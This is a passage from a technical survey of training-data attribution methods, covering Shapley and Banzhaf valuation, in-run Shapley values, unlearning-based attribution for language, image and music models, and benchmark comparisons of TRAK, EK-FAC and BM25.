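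*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) proposed the same use of Shapley's rule in parallel, along with faster approximations. According to Deng and colleagues, permutation sampling for n documents requires training on the order of n² log n models, or about 7 million for 1,000 documents if constants are ignored. One of Jia and colleagues' methods reduces this to n(log n)², about 48,000, by using each trained model to compare many pairs of documents. In practice, it has not been much better than permutation sampling. Even a single random order of the documents can require one training run per document, which is infeasible for a model like Olmo 3.

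### Nearest neighbors as a stand-in

Another way to avoid retraining is to compute exact Shapley values for a simpler model. A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new example by looking at the K training examples most similar to it. Let v be the fraction of those K neighbors that have the right label. Sort the training examples from nearest to farthest and work backward. The farthest gets 1/n if its label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value of the example in position i is then

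value of next-farther example + (right label here − right label there) ÷ K × min(K, i) ÷ i

where "right label" is 1 or 0. Suppose K is 1 and there are three examples, with the nearest and farthest labeled correctly. The farthest gets 0.33, the middle one 0.33 − 0.5 = −0.17, and the nearest −0.17 + 1 = 0.83. The values sum to 1, the score of the full set.

Sorting takes most of the time, so this method works on large datasets. To apply it to a neural network, researchers measure similarity between the network's internal representations of the examples, but the values then describe the nearest-neighbor classifier rather than the network. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that how closely such stand-ins match the original model is unclear. The method also needs labels, so it is poorly suited to a chatbot's open-ended answers.

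### Data Banzhaf and noisy training

Noise in v from the random seed can change how the documents rank. Shapley's rule is sensitive to this noise because it gives some sets far more weight than others. With ten documents, the gain from adding a document to the empty set has a weight of 1/10, while the gain from adding it to any particular set of four has a weight of 1/1,260. Noise in a single training run can therefore change a score considerably.

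Data Banzhaf, a variant that Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia introduced in 2023, gives every set equal weight, which is 1/512 with ten documents. Deng and colleagues report that, of all semivalues, Data Banzhaf can tolerate the largest errors in v without changing the order of any two documents. This is a worst-case guarantee, and other weights can do better if the errors have a known form.

Data Banzhaf also needs fewer models, on the order of n log n, or about 7,000 for 1,000 documents. A document's Banzhaf value is the average v of randomly chosen sets that contain it minus the average v of those that don't, so every trained model helps estimate every document's value. A datamodel fitted without a penalty gives the same values if the random subsets it is fitted to include each document with probability one-half.

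The three rules all score a document by the expected gain from adding it to a random selection of the others, each included with probability t. Leave-one-out sets t to 1, Banzhaf sets it to 0.5, and Shapley averages the gain over all values of t from 0 to 1. If k documents state the same fact, each copy adds something only when the other k − 1 are absent, which has probability (1 − t)^(k − 1). The table shows the resulting score for each copy.

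| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Banzhaf values do not have to sum to the total. In the example with three copies and document B, they sum to 1.25 instead of 1.5. Making the copy A″ doesn't raise its owner's total score, which is still 0.5 for A and A″ together. But if the payer scales the scores to spend a fixed budget, the copy raises the owner's share from 33% to 40%.

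### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang and colleagues' In-Run Data Shapley calculates each document's value during training, one update at a time. The first-order version, which ignores curvature, follows in four steps.

1. At each update, the model trains on a batch of documents. For any part S of the batch, imagine an update that uses only the documents in S. The parameters would move by −step size × (sum of the gradients in S).
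2. Let v(S) be the resulting fall in the loss on the query. For a small step, the loss changes by about the query's gradient times the shift, so v(S) ≈ step size × sum over z in S of (query gradient) · (gradient of z).
3. This sum has a separate term for each document, so a document adds the same amount no matter which others came before it. That amount is its Shapley value for the update.
4. By additivity, the document's value for the whole run is the sum of its values for the separate updates:

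in-run value of z = sum over updates using z of step size × (query gradient) · (gradient of z)

Wang and colleagues put a minus sign in front because they define v as the rise in loss.

The result is TracIn's formula applied at every update instead of at a few saved checkpoints, and it has the same weakness. In the earlier two-update example, the in-run values of 5 and −1.5 add up to 3.5, which is how far the parameter moved overall, but the first number's value of 5 is twice the effect of removing it.

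In-run values measure how much each document helped at the moments when the model trained on it. They do not predict how a model trained without the document would behave, whereas MAGIC does estimate this. Both methods concern one particular run, which Wang and colleagues see as an advantage of the in-run method.

Identical documents can also get different values when Shapley values are calculated for a single training run. Suppose the same small model trains on 10 twice. The parameter moves from 0 to 5, then to 7.5, so the first 10 gets 5 and the second gets 2.5. Shapley values based on retraining would give each 3.75. Symmetry still holds for two copies in the same batch, but two authors who wrote the same story could get different payments because shuffling placed one copy before the other.

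A second-order version adds a correction for interactions within a batch:

−½ × (step size)² × (gradient of z) × (Hessian of the query loss) × (sum of the batch's gradients)

If a batch contains many similar documents, this term usually lowers the value of each. It cannot correct for copies in different batches.

### Cost and evidence on language models

Computing a separate gradient for every document would make training much slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut they call the ghost dot-product. It factors a layer's gradients in the same way as K-FAC. In the simplest kind of layer, the dot product of two documents' gradients is

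(dot product of their inputs) × (dot product of their output gradients)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a dot product of a million numbers with two dot products of 1,000 numbers each. Ordinary training already computes these numbers, and adding the query to each batch provides the query's gradient too.

On one graphics processor, ordinary training of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, processed 76.2 examples per second. The rate was 70.5 with first-order Shapley values and 34.4 with second-order values. Computing the gradients separately reduced the rate to 4.2 for first-order values and 1.8 for second-order values.

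Wang and colleagues checked the approximation at one update partway through training, using 1,000 random orders of a batch of 16. The typical error was about 0.0003. This is good evidence that the formula gives the right values for a single update, but they did not test the effect of leaving a document out of the whole run.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and valued each text by its effect on the loss on held-out text from the same collection. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values. When they retrained the model without those texts, it reached a target loss in about 25% fewer updates than the model trained on all the texts. Filtering with influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

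Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write texts with varying resemblance to a Wikipedia passage about a band, then ranked about 320,000 training texts for each. For texts that shared only the passage's general topic, such as a story about a violinist, the original passage ranked 146th on average by first-order in-run values, 292nd by influence functions and 20,917th by BM25. They conclude that some data owners deserve royalties even for outputs that don't resemble their work. The ranking is weak support for this because a document can rank that high and still contribute almost nothing, and they did not remove the passage and retrain to measure its effect.

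The original formula also assumes plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, using the same model and data. The researchers estimated Shapley values under each optimizer by retraining on random subsets of the data, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.058. Sampling noise may explain part of the disagreement, but a document's value under one optimizer need not hold under another.

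Ding and colleagues adapted the in-run formula to Adam by holding its running averages fixed within each update and treating its scaling as linear. Their values correlated above 0.99 with the measured contributions, and training kept about 95% of its normal speed. In their own test with rewritten Wikipedia passages, the original formula ranked the source 166th on average, even when the query repeated part of it word for word, while the Adam version gave it an average rank of 3.4.

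Neither version can easily trace an unexpected output, because the query must be available before training starts, and nobody would have known to include the Moon claim. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) lists this requirement as a key limitation. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the values afterward, which is essentially what TracIn does.

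### Why high values can make a bad training set

Shapley values divide value fairly among documents, but they are not necessarily a good guide to choosing data. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) shows that choosing data by Shapley value can be no better than choosing at random when the value function is unrestricted.

The three-document example shows why. A, A′ and B each have a Shapley value of 0.5, and the best pair is B with either A or A′, worth 1.5. Now suppose that A and A′ are instead two halves of an explanation, worth 1 together and nothing apart. All three Shapley values are still 0.5, so someone who sees only those values cannot tell the two cases apart. But the best pair is now A and A′, worth 1, while either half with B is worth only 0.5.

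Choosing documents by Shapley value can even be worse than choosing them at random. If the duplicated fact is worth 1.2 instead of 1, A and A′ get 0.6 each and B still gets 0.5. The two highest-valued documents are then the duplicates, which are worth 1.2 together, while a random pair is worth 1.53 on average.

Shapley values do select the best set of a given size if each document has a fixed amount of merit and v depends only on the set's total merit, increasing with it. A document with more merit then adds more to any set, so the Shapley values rank the documents correctly. These assumptions may roughly hold when examples differ mainly in whether they are labeled correctly, which would help explain Ghorbani and Zou's good results. They fit web text poorly because it contains many repeated stories.

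### Fair according to which value function?

The Shapley value is unique only after someone has chosen the value function and the players, and both choices can change who gets paid. This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that the value's uniqueness leaves no ambiguity about which attribution framework to use.

The scale used to measure value also affects how the total is divided. In the original three-document example, squaring v would leave the ranking of training sets unchanged but raise B's share of the total from 33% to 41%.

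The choice of test data can matter more. When Ghorbani and Zou valued patient records from 22 British health centers for predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham center got a clearly negative value. They suggest that its patients differed from the general population. Elsewhere, older people were more likely to have the diagnosis, but in Nottingham, patients with and without it did not differ significantly in age. The same records might have received high values if the test set had come from Nottingham. Paying centers by these values would penalize a center for having unusual patients, even if its records were accurate.

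Ghorbani and Zou consider this dependence desirable, because data that helps with one task may be useless for another. They also say they do not propose paying people exactly according to their data's value. A payment scheme could partly answer the objection by having contributors agree on the value function in advance, and additivity would allow that function to combine several measures. But the contributors would still have to negotiate the weight of each measure, which Shapley's conditions do not determine.

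Some researchers would drop the efficiency requirement. Deng and colleagues describe the argument that test-set performance is not money, and that a ranking is enough for finding bad labels or choosing data. That is reasonable for debugging, but a royalty scheme divides a fixed sum, so the shares must add up to that sum.

The cost also depends on the choice of players. Deng and colleagues think Shapley values are most promising for large units such as copyright owners. With ten publishers, an exact calculation needs 1,024 models, one for each combination. Training them would still cost about $1.4 billion, based on Olmo 3's estimated training cost and an average combination containing half the data. Grouping documents by owner also brings back the incentive to split a company in two.

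## Attribution by making a model forget

Data Shapley needs either many retrained models or a query chosen before training begins. Unlearning-based attribution avoids both by starting from a finished model. The usual way to make a model forget a text is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the ordinary training update so that each step raises the loss on that text.

### Forgetting the document or forgetting the output

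*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) presented two methods. UnTrac imitates leave-one-out retraining by unlearning a training dataset and measuring how much the loss on the query rises. UnTrac-Inv does the reverse, unlearning the query and measuring how much the loss rises on each part of the training data. To trace the Moon claim with UnTrac-Inv, the developer would make the chatbot forget the claim, then look for the training pages it now predicts worse. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) applied this second approach to image models, unlearning a generated picture to find the training images that influenced it.

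The direction determines how many times the developer has to unlearn something:

| | Unlearning each document | Unlearning each query |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning runs for N documents and Q queries | N | Q |
| Loss measurements | (N + 1) × Q | (Q + 1) × N |
| Unlearning runs for a million documents and ten queries | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Both directions need about ten million loss measurements in the last case, but these take relatively little compute because they don't require gradients. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang and colleagues, 2024) found that computing a gradient took up to 11 times as long as running the model once.

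A single query can still take longer than training the model. Wang and colleagues needed two minutes to make their model unlearn a picture and 20 hours to measure the loss on all 118,287 training images, compared with 16 hours to train the model.

Unlearning the query works only if training on a document changes the model's loss on the query about as much as training on the query would change its loss on the document. Ko and colleagues call this the mirrored influence hypothesis. Influence functions satisfy the hypothesis exactly. The Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the document and the query leaves the score unchanged.

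Ko and colleagues also tested the hypothesis by retraining. They compared how removing a training image affected a test image with how adding the test image affected the training image. For logistic regression, the correlation was at least 0.97 on three image collections, but the rank correlations were only 0.73 to 0.90. For neural networks, the effects of single images were too small to separate from the noise, so the researchers used 30 groups of images with between 0% and 100% wrong labels. The correlations were 0.86 to 0.98, but groups that different are much easier to tell apart than ordinary web pages.

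### How unlearning leads back to influence functions

Wang and colleagues show that one small unlearning step gives nearly the same score as an influence function.

1. The unlearned model should predict the query badly and the training data as well as before. To find it, minimize −(loss on the query) + (n ÷ 2) × shift × F × shift, where the shift is the movement away from the trained parameters. F is the Fisher information matrix, which averages the products of pairs of gradient entries over the training data. It stands in for the Hessian, so the second term penalizes movements that would hurt predictions of the training data.
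2. At the trained parameters, this penalty has no slope, and its curvature is n × F. One curvature-corrected step therefore gives shift = (inverse F) × (query gradient) ÷ n.
3. To first order, the loss on a training document z changes by the gradient of z times the shift.

Together these give

change in loss on z ≈ (gradient of z) × (inverse F) × (query gradient) ÷ n

which is the influence function with F in place of the Hessian. A smaller step multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

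In the earlier example, a model with one parameter, θ, was trained on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which put θ at 4. The query was the number 3. Unlearning the query with one full step moves θ to 4.2, and the loss on 10 falls from 18 to 16.82. The score for 10 is −1.18, compared with −1.2 from the influence function and −0.375 from retraining. Unlearning differs slightly from the influence function because it measures the new loss on 10 instead of extrapolating it. But it keeps the influence function's larger error, which came from treating the loss on the query as a straight line.

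Taking more steps doesn't fix this. Minimizing the whole expression in step 1 moves θ to 4.25 and the score to −1.47, even further from the true value. If the developer drops the penalty and repeats the uphill step, the distance between θ and 3 grows by 20% each time. After ten steps θ is about 9.2, and the model predicts 1, 2 and 4 very badly, although the aim was to forget only 3. Researchers call this kind of damage catastrophic forgetting.

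In neural networks, extra unlearning steps sometimes make attribution more accurate. UnTrac became more accurate with more passes over the dataset it was unlearning. UnTrac-Inv improved for the first few passes and then got worse. It performed poorly throughout when it unlearned one example at a time instead of 256. Isonuma and Titov suggest that influence functions often do badly because they correspond to only one step. Wang and colleagues found that one step was enough for a small image model, but 100 steps worked much better for versions of Stable Diffusion, a far larger model.

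### Forgetting without collateral damage

In Wang and colleagues' removal tests, gradient ascent without the Fisher matrix, which protects the model's other knowledge, did no better than choosing training images at random. Adding the matrix gave much better results, even though they used only its diagonal, which treats every parameter as independent.

In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) protect the model's other knowledge by continuing ordinary training during unlearning. Each update lowers the loss on a batch of training images and raises the loss on the generated image, giving the second goal a weight of 0.2.

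Researchers disagree about which layers to update. Wang and colleagues got their best results by changing only the weights that connect the words of a prompt to parts of the picture. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025) found the equivalent weights the worst choice for a music generator and updated all the transformer layers instead (*Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*). Serrà and colleagues updated only the layers that process each position in the image separately. Also updating the rest of each transformer block lowered their test score by about 3%. The right choice seems to depend on the model, so a developer can't just copy it from an earlier study.

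A natural limit makes it easier to decide when to stop unlearning. Serrà and colleagues stop when the loss on the generated image reaches 95% of an untrained model's loss. They also cap the loss so that the model isn't pushed to do worse than an untrained one. Using a fixed number of steps without the cap lowered the test score by about 4%.

Image and music generators of this kind are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from a picture or recording. The loss on a training image depends on the noise added to it. If the original and unlearned models get different noise, the difference in loss may come only from the noise. Serrà and colleagues use the same 100 noise samples for both models and for every training image. Dropping this precaution lowered their score by 19%, more than any other change they tried.

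They also divide each change in loss by the sum of the losses before and after. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 then scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.09. This prevents training images that were always hard to predict from dominating the ranking.

### Moving a language model both ways

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* makes two copies of the model. It trains one copy for ten steps to make the output less likely and the other for ten steps to make it more likely, both with Fisher protection. A training block's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

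The table shows tail-patch results for two small models, one trained on Wikipedia and one on books. Each number is the percentage change in the probability of the output after one training step on the ten highest-scored blocks.

| Method | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional optimization | 77.7 | 355.1 |
| BM25 | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| Gecko (similarity of meaning) | 29.9 | 215.8 |
| TrackStar | 8.9 | 56.2 |
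| Random blocks | 8.8 | 50.0 |

With only the top block, BM25 performed best on Wikipedia and Gecko performed best on books. TrackStar ran without its query-specific curvature correction, so its scores may understate its performance. The second copy seems worthwhile because, with the top three Wikipedia blocks, combining forgetting and learning scored 101.2, compared with 83.4 for forgetting alone and 22.5 for learning alone.

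Bidirectional optimization also did best in the removal test on four texts. Deleting the blocks it ranked highest raised the loss more than deleting those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. However, the training set in this test had only two million tokens.

Like the tail-patch results, the method's scores ignore direction, so someone investigating the Moon claim should keep the sign. The method also needs two passes over the whole training set for each output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* acknowledges that this is impractical for the largest language models.

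### Mirrored unlearning for images

Serrà and colleagues tested their method, MUCS, with a removal test. They generated 20 images, deleted the 2% of training images that an attribution method ranked highest for each one, and retrained from scratch. They generated the images again from the same random seeds. Diffusion models usually produce very similar pictures from the same seed even after a random 40% of their training data is removed, so a large change suggests that the deleted images mattered.

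They repeated this six times, for 120 images in total. The table shows how often an image changed more when they deleted the images a method chose than when they deleted random ones, averaged over four measures of similarity. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Small photographs | Artworks | Captioned photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |
| DAS, an influence-function method | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
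| DINO, an image-similarity method | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| Unprotected ascent, from Ko and colleagues | 0.539 | 0.642 | 0.624 |
| Fisher-protected ascent, from Wang and colleagues | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |

MUCS was also faster, taking 23 to 57 minutes per image compared with 41 to 114 for DAS. Its lead was smallest on captioned photographs, where DINO beat it on one of the four measures. Adding similarity scores that take little compute raised MUCS's result on the photographs from 0.757 to 0.801 but worsened its results on the other two collections.

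The last row is surprising because Wang and colleagues had reported good results for their method on captioned photographs. In their test, removing the 500 images it ranked highest raised the loss on the output as much as removing about 57,500 random ones, nearly half the training set. The best influence-function method was close behind, at 55,800. Serrà and colleagues used a different model and tuned the two older unlearning methods only on the small photographs, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it does suggest that the method is hard to transfer.

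In the rerun, Wang and colleagues' method also chose many of the same training images for unrelated outputs. Its top choices for two outputs overlapped by 26% to 40%, compared with 2% by chance and 3% to 4% for MUCS. This probably also worsened the method's test results, since overlapping choices meant that fewer images were deleted in total.

### Music generators

Choi and colleagues at Sony applied Wang and colleagues' approach to a music generator trained on 115,000 tracks. One unlearning step took about 20 minutes on one processor, and measuring the loss on every track took about five hours on eight processors.

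To choose their settings, the researchers unlearned 40 training tracks one at a time and checked whether each came first in its own ranking. At first the average rank was 6,616. The program pads short tracks with silence to a standard length of two minutes, so unlearning a short track mostly made the model forget silence. Excluding the silence from the unlearning brought the average rank to 1. They kept the silence in the scoring because excluding it there too made some very short tracks appear in the results for many different targets.

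This check is necessary but weak, because the procedure directly raises the loss on the track that should rank first. Choi and colleagues compared their scores for 16 newly generated tracks with those of similarity-based methods, but such methods cannot show which tracks caused the output. The trade publication Complete Music Update (2026) noted a fairly big gap between a newspaper headline about the work and what the paper demonstrates. *ARIA* (2026) offers ways to diagnose music attribution scores but leaves establishing the causal influence of individual tracks to future work.

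### Forgetting or suppression?

Raising the loss on an output does not necessarily remove whatever produced it. Suppose unlearning the Moon claim mainly makes the word "Moon" less likely after "visible from the". The chatbot will make the claim less often, but it may still associate the Great Wall with being visible from space. The loss will rise on astronomy pages that use the same phrase, but perhaps not on the pages that led to the claim. The scores would then reflect how the procedure suppressed the output rather than where the output came from.

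Attribution scores from unlearning can depend on the unlearning procedure. When Isonuma and Titov used UnTrac to trace toxic text to eight pretraining datasets, its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the results of retraining if unlearning used the Adam optimizer, but −0.15 with plain gradient ascent. The model and the data were the same in both cases.

They also fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on four small tasks and examined which ones had helped it with a test task. Two of the four were relevant to the test. The other two were unrelated, but one of them required answers in the same format as the test. Retraining showed that the two unrelated tasks had about equally little influence. UnTrac scored the one with the matching format clearly higher, presumably because unlearning it also damaged the model's ability to answer in that format, but still ranked both relevant tasks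 above both unrelated ones.

A partial remedy is to subtract the changes that occur whatever the model forgets. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) average each training example's scores over many outputs and subtract that average, leaving the part specific to an output or a group of similar outputs. They tested this on music generators with gradient-based methods, but the calculation needs only the scores, so it would work for unlearning too. It would remove a training image that ranks high for every output, but not the astronomy pages in the Moon example, because those score high only for outputs with similar wording.

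The main reply to the objection is that the model doesn't have to truly forget, as long as the scores predict what retraining would do. Serrà and colleagues accept that unlearning an output doesn't show that a training image caused it, so they rely on removal tests. MUCS does well in those tests, which is hard to explain if its scores reflect only suppression. Wang and colleagues also checked whether removing images affected the target output more than others. After they deleted the top 500 images for an output and retrained, that output changed by an average of 0.054 (in mean squared error), while unrelated outputs changed by 0.041.

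Such checks test the top-ranked images only as a group, so some of the deleted images may have had no effect. Beating random deletion is also weak evidence, because deleting images that merely look similar to the output often beats it too. When Serrà and colleagues deleted images for 20 outputs at once, a change in one output could have come from deletions meant for another.

The results also don't carry over automatically to a new model. For biased text, UnTrac-Inv's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with retraining results when the eight pretraining datasets were the same size, but 0.28 when they were not. Isonuma and Titov chose their settings using retraining results for toxic text, on a model with only 125 million parameters. A developer who can't afford to retrain a large chatbot has no such results to tune against. Ko and colleagues suggest using known duplicates, but that is the same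 weak check Choi and colleagues used. Specially built ensembles of diffusion models avoid the problem by allowing exact removal, but the developer has to plan for it before training.

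## How the methods compare when the right answer is known

The cleanest retrieval tests use invented facts, which a model can have learned only from the documents that state them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* applies this idea in its Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which varies one feature of the training data at a time to see what makes methods fail.

### Invented facts, repeated and imitated

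In the benchmark's main test, Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, learned 50 made-up functions. Each function returns the same value for every input, and the names and values are symbols the model had never seen. Another language model wrote the training documents, which were about 140 words each and took forms such as tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. The queries took the form "The output of f(67) is", with a phrase and numbers that did not appear in the documents about the functions.

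A harder version added one look-alike for every document. Each is a single line that copies the query's wording and ends in the right value but describes a different function. In the Moon case, the equivalent would be a page with the claim that some other building is visible from the Moon.

If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among a method's N highest-ranked documents.

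| Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC | BM25 | TRAK with look-alikes | EK-FAC with look-alikes | BM25 with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

Most other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 even without look-alikes. Some of TRAK's decline comes from compressing the gradients too much, as the analysis by Tong and colleagues would predict. When TRAK kept about 127,000 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000, its recall with 50 documents per fact was 0.51.

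Repetition may not be the only reason recall fell. Training lasted about 1,000 updates regardless of the number of documents, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact and four times when there were 50. Each of 50 documents that state the same fact also probably has a leave-one-out effect near zero, like the two Moon blogs, so a method that estimated those effects perfectly could do badly on this test.

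The task was easy for BM25 because a function's name appears in the query and in the documents about that function, but almost nowhere else. The Moon claim contains no such word.

In a second test, the model learned rules for sending objects to one of two queues, Cedar and Birch. For example, suitcases with a red strap go to Birch. The queries used different nouns, such as "valise", and new combinations of properties. No gradient method had a recall above 0.32, while BM25 again scored 1.00 because the queries and documents shared the words for the properties.

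### Why averaging hides the evidence

Scores for individual tokens show where the gradient methods go wrong. In one document about a queue rule, the names of objects scored highest, rather than "Cedar" and "Birch". The document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 for a query about its own rule.

One cause is the training loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a token. The loss, −log p, changes at a rate of −1 ÷ p as p changes. The negative log-odds, −log(p ÷ (1 − p)), change at a rate of −1 ÷ (p(1 − p)). Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1 − p, so

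gradient of the loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

A token predicted with a probability of 0.99 keeps 1% of its log-odds gradient, while a token predicted at 0.10 keeps 90%. After training, the model confidently predicts the value of a function it has learned, so the token that states the fact contributes little to the score, and surprising but irrelevant words dominate. Using log-odds gradients moved the highest scores in the document about the queue rule to the queue names and raised the document to 12th place.

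The other cause is averaging over a whole document. Suppose the real document has 240 tokens, of which five score 10 each and the rest score zero. Its average is 0.21. A 12-token look-alike with one token that scores 5 and the rest zero has an average of 0.42, so it ranks higher. Averaging only the ten highest token scores gives 5 for the real document and 0.5 for the look-alike.

The table shows how each change affects recall, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. Gradient similarity here is the plain dot product.

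| Method | Scoring | Functions | Functions with look-alikes | Queue rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Ordinary loss, average of all tokens | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| EK-FAC | Ordinary loss, top ten tokens | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| EK-FAC | Log-odds, average of all tokens | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC | Log-odds, sum of all tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC | Log-odds, top ten tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
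| Gradient similarity | Ordinary loss, average of all tokens | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Gradient similarity | Ordinary loss, top ten tokens | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Gradient similarity | Log-odds, average of all tokens | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Gradient similarity | Log-odds, sum of all tokens | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Gradient similarity | Log-odds, top ten tokens | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

With log-odds gradients, summing the token scores instead of averaging them was alone enough to fix most of the trouble with look-alikes. Much of it therefore came from the look-alikes being about 20 times shorter than the real documents. Longer look-alikes might have been less of a problem for the original scores.

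Across six methods, using both log-odds gradients and the top ten tokens raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. But the best number of tokens depends on the task, and a developer investigating a real chatbot has no known answers to use in choosing it.

TRAK and TrackStar still did poorly with look-alikes after the changes. TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, but it also includes a factor of 1 − p. This factor was about 0.18 for the look-alikes and 0.008 for the real documents, which the model had memorized, so a look-alike ranked first for every query. Dropping the factor raised TRAK's average recall with look-alikes only from 0.00 to 0.24. TRAK compresses the gradient of the whole document at once, so it has no token scores to choose from. TrackStar's recall with look-alikes reached only 0.13. It scales every document's gradient to the same length, which probably favors short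 documents.

### Removing documents that never state the fact

One theoretical objection to the log-odds correction is that the model was trained on the ordinary loss, so the influence formula uses that loss's gradient, which includes the factor 1 − p. Without this factor, the score no longer estimates the quantity the formula was derived for. Even if the corrected score finds the right documents, it may not predict how removing them would change the model, but retraining without them can test whether it does.

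*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* includes a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, the fact-tracing benchmark that *TRAK* also used. The benchmark's annotations list the examples that state each fact. For each method, the test removed the 11,522 training examples, out of about 1.56 million, that the method selected for 50 facts, then retrained a model with 300 million parameters from eight seeds. With no examples removed, retrained models answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average.

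| Examples removed | Share of the annotated examples removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds without the 1 − p factor | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 |
| Gradient similarity, original | 8% | 7 |
| Gradient similarity, log-odds and top ten tokens | 18% | 23 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
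| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 |

The log-odds correction clearly helped here, probably in part because it offsets the low-loss penalty on examples the model learned early. Using only the top ten tokens made little further difference.

The original TRAK did much worse here than in its own paper, where removing the training examples it selected lowered accuracy by 34%. The paper's experiment averaged scores from several models, while this one used only one. The paper's experiment also counted a retrained model's ordinary mistakes as damage from the removal.

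BM25 found most of the examples that state the facts, but removing them did less harm than removing EK-FAC's choices, most of which state something else. Some of EK-FAC's choices seem to have taught the model how to answer a whole type of question. Removing EK-FAC's choices also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces, by 14 points, compared with 2 points for BM25's. A developer who deleted EK-FAC's top documents for the Moon claim might also damage the chatbot's correct answers about what people can see from space.

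### Grammar is easier to trace than facts

Pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning on a few thousand documents. Sindlinger and colleagues filtered a grammatical pattern or fact out of the training data for small GPT-2-type models, which they pretrained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They then ranked 5 million sentences by the contrast between a correct and an incorrect query to find the kind that the filter had removed.

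The table gives the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the pattern, for the models trained on the most data.

| Pattern | Example | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question word next to its noun | Which girls ran? | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
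| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods on every pattern. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, where matching the pronoun is enough to find the right answer. It did about as well as K-FAC on question words and worse on the other two patterns.

Some of K-FAC's apparent mistakes were reasonable. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but still links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. The labels were also imperfect. In a hand check of the filter for question words, only 62% of the sentences it caught had the pattern, and it missed 38% of all sentences that had it.

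Facts were much harder. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, for the model trained on a general collection of text, and at most 26% for the model trained on Wikipedia.

Establishing where a fact came from was also harder. For each fact that the Wikipedia model knew, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of the fact, and sentences that named only one part unless that name was very common. The retrained model still correctly answered 398 of the 659 questions that the full model had answered correctly. It also correctly answered 158 questions that the full model had got wrong, perhaps because the removals had weakened competing wrong answers. For instance, with Warsaw mostly gone from the data, the model could answer Prague when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic.

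Of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for the Wikipedia model, about 66% named only one part of the fact, and 19% named both. Others contained the relation, such as "capital of", with a different country or none at all. These could be real influences, since a model can guess an answer partly from how often it has seen the name. But 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame this on scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short sentence. Short texts had the same unfair advantage with the invented functions.

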